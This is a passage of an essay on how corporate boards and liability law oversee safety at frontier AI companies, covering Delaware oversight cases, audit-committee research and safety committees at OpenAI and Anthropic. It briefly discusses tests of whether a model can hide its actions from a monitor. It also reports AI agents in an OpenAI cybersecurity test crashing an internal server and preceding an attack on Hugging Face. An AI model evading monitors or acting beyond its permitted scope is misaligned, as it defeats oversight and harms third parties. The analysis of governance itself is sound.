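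In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, to proceed. Listeria in its ice cream had killed three people in 2015. Managers had known about contamination in the factories for years, but the board's minutes contained no record of anyone telling the directors. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this didn't show any effort by the board itself to oversee safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

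A Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee focused on financial risks. The directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim proceed, and Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise.

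Model safety is probably mission critical for a company whose main product is a frontier model. A board that never discussed it would now be in a weak legal position, which gives the Accord's signatories a good reason to set up a committee. But a committee that meets and keeps minutes removes much of the case shareholders could bring, even if it does the job badly. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which hackers had reached thousands of customers, even though the full board had allegedly gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge thought this was poor oversight, but not bad faith.

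### What a written warning changes

A written warning makes it easier to show that directors knew about a problem. Clovis Oncology, a drug developer, had told investors that its lung cancer drug was doing well in a trial. Its directors had allegedly seen reports showing that managers were counting results the trial's rules excluded. In 2019 a Delaware judge allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the directors to proceed. An audit report on an AI company's broken monitor could likewise be used to show that its directors knew about the failure.

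Auditors' reports to the board have become more valuable to shareholders since March 2025, when Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can inspect before suing. They can usually get minutes and papers from the board and its committees, but no longer managers' emails, so a problem that managers discuss only among themselves may leave no record that shareholders can find. This gives managers some reason to keep bad news from the board, or to have a law firm commission the audit and then claim that the report is confidential legal advice.

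The subject of the warning also matters, because Delaware courts are much more willing to hold directors responsible for letting a company break the law than for letting it take a foolish risk. The Accord isn't law, so a report that a company had broken its promises under the Accord might not help shareholders much in a suit against directors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a report that a company had ignored its framework could serve as a warning of a legal violation. If the company followed a weak framework, its directors would be much safer from a lawsuit, even if the public was in danger.

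*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, covers 25 years of lawsuits against American public companies and identifies only 13 cases in which outside directors paid out of their own pockets. One was Enron, where ten directors paid $13 million between them. Insurance or the company covered almost everyone else.

A lawsuit still takes up directors' time and hurts their reputations, so they would presumably like to avoid one. The easiest way is to discuss the auditor's finding, ask managers for a plan and record both in the minutes, which makes bad faith very hard to prove. These steps might also get the monitor fixed, but directors don't have to delay the release to be safe from liability. Personal liability therefore gives directors a good reason to respond to a warning but only a weak reason to respond in a way that costs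 the company a lot of money, which is less than supporters of the liability argument need.

After OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the company's Safety and Security Committee in writing, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that employees were afraid to talk to evaluators. The committee's members can't later say they weren't told. It is less clear whether they must act, because the letter describes a worsening culture and not an obvious breach of law.

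### Signatories outside Delaware or off the exchange

SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The following year, Texas changed its law to let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts SpaceX's value at its June share sale at about $1.77 trillion. If SpaceX set the threshold at 3%, shareholders would have needed about $53 billion of its shares to sue. Texas also requires them to prove something like fraud or a knowing violation of law. The Caremark cases are therefore a poor guide to the legal risk SpaceX's directors face.

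OpenAI has been the only signatory without listed shares since Anthropic joined Nasdaq on 19 November. The duty of oversight applies to unlisted companies too, as it did to Blue Bell, but they have fewer shareholders who might sue and aren't covered by the audit committee rule that the SEC adopted in 2003. They also have no daily share price that could fall when an auditor reports a problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. The law mostly protects directors who choose caution. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. An investor who bought the shares anyway would struggle to sue over a delayed model. But if directors neglect the public's interests, only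 shareholders can sue, and they may not want to.

### What researchers know about audit committees

We can judge boards by lawsuits or by comparing companies with different kinds of audit committee. In 1996 the accounting researcher Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that hadn't. About 41% of the fraudulent companies had an audit committee, compared with 63% of the others, but Beasley found no significant effect after accounting for other differences between the companies. The share of outside directors on the whole board mattered more.

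Most later studies were about who sat on the committee. April Klein (2002) searched 692 annual results from large American companies for unusual accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulation. These adjustments were smaller at companies where independent directors made up most of the audit committee. Klein found no further benefit when every member was independent, although Congress made that compulsory the same year.

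The evidence on expertise is more consistent. Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters (2004) matched 88 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 88 that didn't. Corrections were less common at companies whose audit committees were independent, met at least four times a year, or included a financial expert. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha (2005) similarly compared 159 pairs of companies. They found no link between corrections and the committee's independence, but corrections were again less common at companies with an independent financial expert.

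It's hard to tell whether the experts caused this. An experienced accountant can choose between several boards and will probably turn down a company whose accounts look suspicious. Companies that care about accurate accounts may also hire both a good expert and good finance staff. The number of corrections is an imperfect measure too, because a vigilant committee might find more errors and so make more corrections.

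*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines board changes that companies hadn't chosen. After Enron, new rules forced some companies to add outside directors, while others already had enough. Company performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where learning about it was difficult. The study measured profits and share values, not safety or honest accounts, but the result is worrying for frontier AI companies, whose most important information is technical, secret and out of date within months.

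### What expertise a safety committee needs

American listed companies must disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert. The SEC defines an expert as someone who understands accounting rules and internal controls, can judge how managers apply those rules to estimates, and has relevant experience, perhaps as an accountant or as an executive who supervised one.

The equivalent on a safety committee would be a director who can judge an estimate of what a model can do and recognise when a reassuring result is weak. The director wouldn't need to run the tests. Suppose managers report that a model failed all 50 attempts to hide its actions from a monitor. The director would ask whether the testers had trained the model to try its hardest, whether it recognised the test, and how many attempts a real deployment would allow. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would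 still fail all 50 about 8% of the time.

It matters how broadly "expert" is defined. Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu (2005) studied how share prices moved when companies appointed 702 outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new director had accounting experience, but not when the director qualified as a financial expert only through broader business experience. Investors can be wrong, but their reaction suggests that having run a large company isn't a full substitute for knowing the subject.

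OpenAI's committee has the relevant technical knowledge. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano, who joined in September, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term" and didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He is therefore unlikely to need persuading that a broken monitor matters.

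KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the current members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. That should have taught him how to deal with an outside body that can reject a product and how companies overstate trial results. Neither man is an AI safety researcher, so they would depend more than a researcher would on staff or outside advisers to tell them whether a test was any good.

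### Meta's privacy committee

Meta has already had to run a system very close to the Accord's four layers. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, as Meta was then called, for violating the earlier privacy order under which PwC had assessed its controls. The company also had to accept a new 20-year order.

| Layer | Meta's privacy order | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | A detailed privacy programme, with a written review of risky new products | Controls on what models can do, with standards still to come |
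| Internal team | Compliance officers whom only the board's privacy committee can remove | A team whose position in the company is open |
| Outside assessor | The FTC must approve the assessor, who has to do its own tests and not rely mainly on managers' statements | The company chooses an auditor or evaluator |
| Board committee | Independent directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can't remove alone | An independent committee, with no rule on removal |
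| Chief executive | Zuckerberg certifies compliance to the FTC and risks prosecution for a false certificate | No certificate |

The order is stricter than the Accord in every row, and a regulator can enforce it. On 3 May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken it. It said Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app, and about how much data outside developers could still get. Some of this conduct predated the new order, which took effect in 2020. The FTC also cited the outside assessor, who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that the agency considered a substantial risk to the public.

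The assessor found serious faults at a company that was paying it, which critics say private auditors won't do, and its report reached someone outside the company who could act on it. It's less clear what the privacy committee did with the same findings, since its discussions aren't public.

The FTC proposed banning Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. An adverse finding by the assessor would have blocked releases automatically, without any decision by the board. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and went to court, arguing that the FTC had no right to rewrite the order by itself. Judges refused to halt the case in 2023 and 2024, but by mid-2025 the FTC still hadn't made a final decision, and Meta had released many products in the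 meantime.

Meta's shareholders also brought an oversight claim in Delaware. They accused Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers of letting the company break the FTC's first privacy order, and wanted them to repay billions of dollars in penalties and costs. The case went to trial in July 2025, which is very unusual, and the defendants settled on the second day for $190 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement was large for such cases, but it was less than 4% of the penalty Facebook paid in 2019 and came seven years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

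### Who could stop a release

Any board can order its managers to delay a model. The table shows which board committee would probably see an auditor's report first, and who could replace directors who annoyed the managers. Some companies may form new committees before the Accord's 31 January deadline.

| Signatory | Relevant board body in December 2026 | Members and independence | Power to stop a release | Who controls the votes |
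|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Audit committee | Independent directors, as listing rules require | None announced | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Audit committee; privacy committee under the FTC order | Independent directors | None announced for AI models | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Nvidia | Audit committee | Independent directors | None announced | No single shareholder |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Audit committee | New listings have a year to make every member independent | None announced | Elon Musk |
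| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Kolter (chair), Christiano and other directors of the OpenAI Foundation; no executives | Yes | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Narasimhan and Liddell, neither an executive | None announced | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for most board seats; the founders for most other votes |

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, directors can be legally independent and still owe their seats to a founder. A director who delayed a valuable model could lose the next election, and outside shareholders can do little to help. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. Ordinary shareholders can replace Nvidia's directors more easily,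 but they may be even keener than a founder on an early release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to act on a bad report. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of that business's directors and can replace them at any time. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman left the committee when OpenAI gave it authority to delay launches.

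The committee has used this authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that have criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour. The testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee can slow down a frontier AI company, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

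The directors of OpenAI's business also have an unusual legal reason to listen to auditors. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, when they decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI hasn't explained how it decides which matters count as safety and security.

The committee may not always hear about problems in time. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed testing three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee was in the same position as Blue Bell's directors,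 despite its far greater power and expertise.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter process since then, with a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But it says only that the committee "may" oversee these decisions, so an auditor couldn't fault OpenAI for leaving the committee out.

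The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that they have their own staff. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to check, and two who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Christiano's appointment helps a little, because he and Kolter are only non-voting observers on the business's board. A few full-time engineers working for the committee would probably help more, because they could read the auditor's evidence and inspect the monitor themselves.

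### Anthropic's trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic, and recent choices include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve (Anthropic). The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Narasimhan joined the board, and both members of the safety and risk committee are trust appointees.

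The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a release themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, and one of the four seats is harder for them to change. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Anthropic can put an executive there because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its independence rules.

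Suppose the safety and risk committee wants to delay a model for three months and the founders don't. The trust can count on at most three directors, the three it can replace if they disagree. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections, so the trust can't force a delay unless the seventh director votes for it. In practice, the founders might well agree with the committee, since they left OpenAI partly over safety.

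The founders may also be able to change the arrangement itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the share filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Because employees also own shares, they may be reluctant to vote for a delay that could lower the shares' value.
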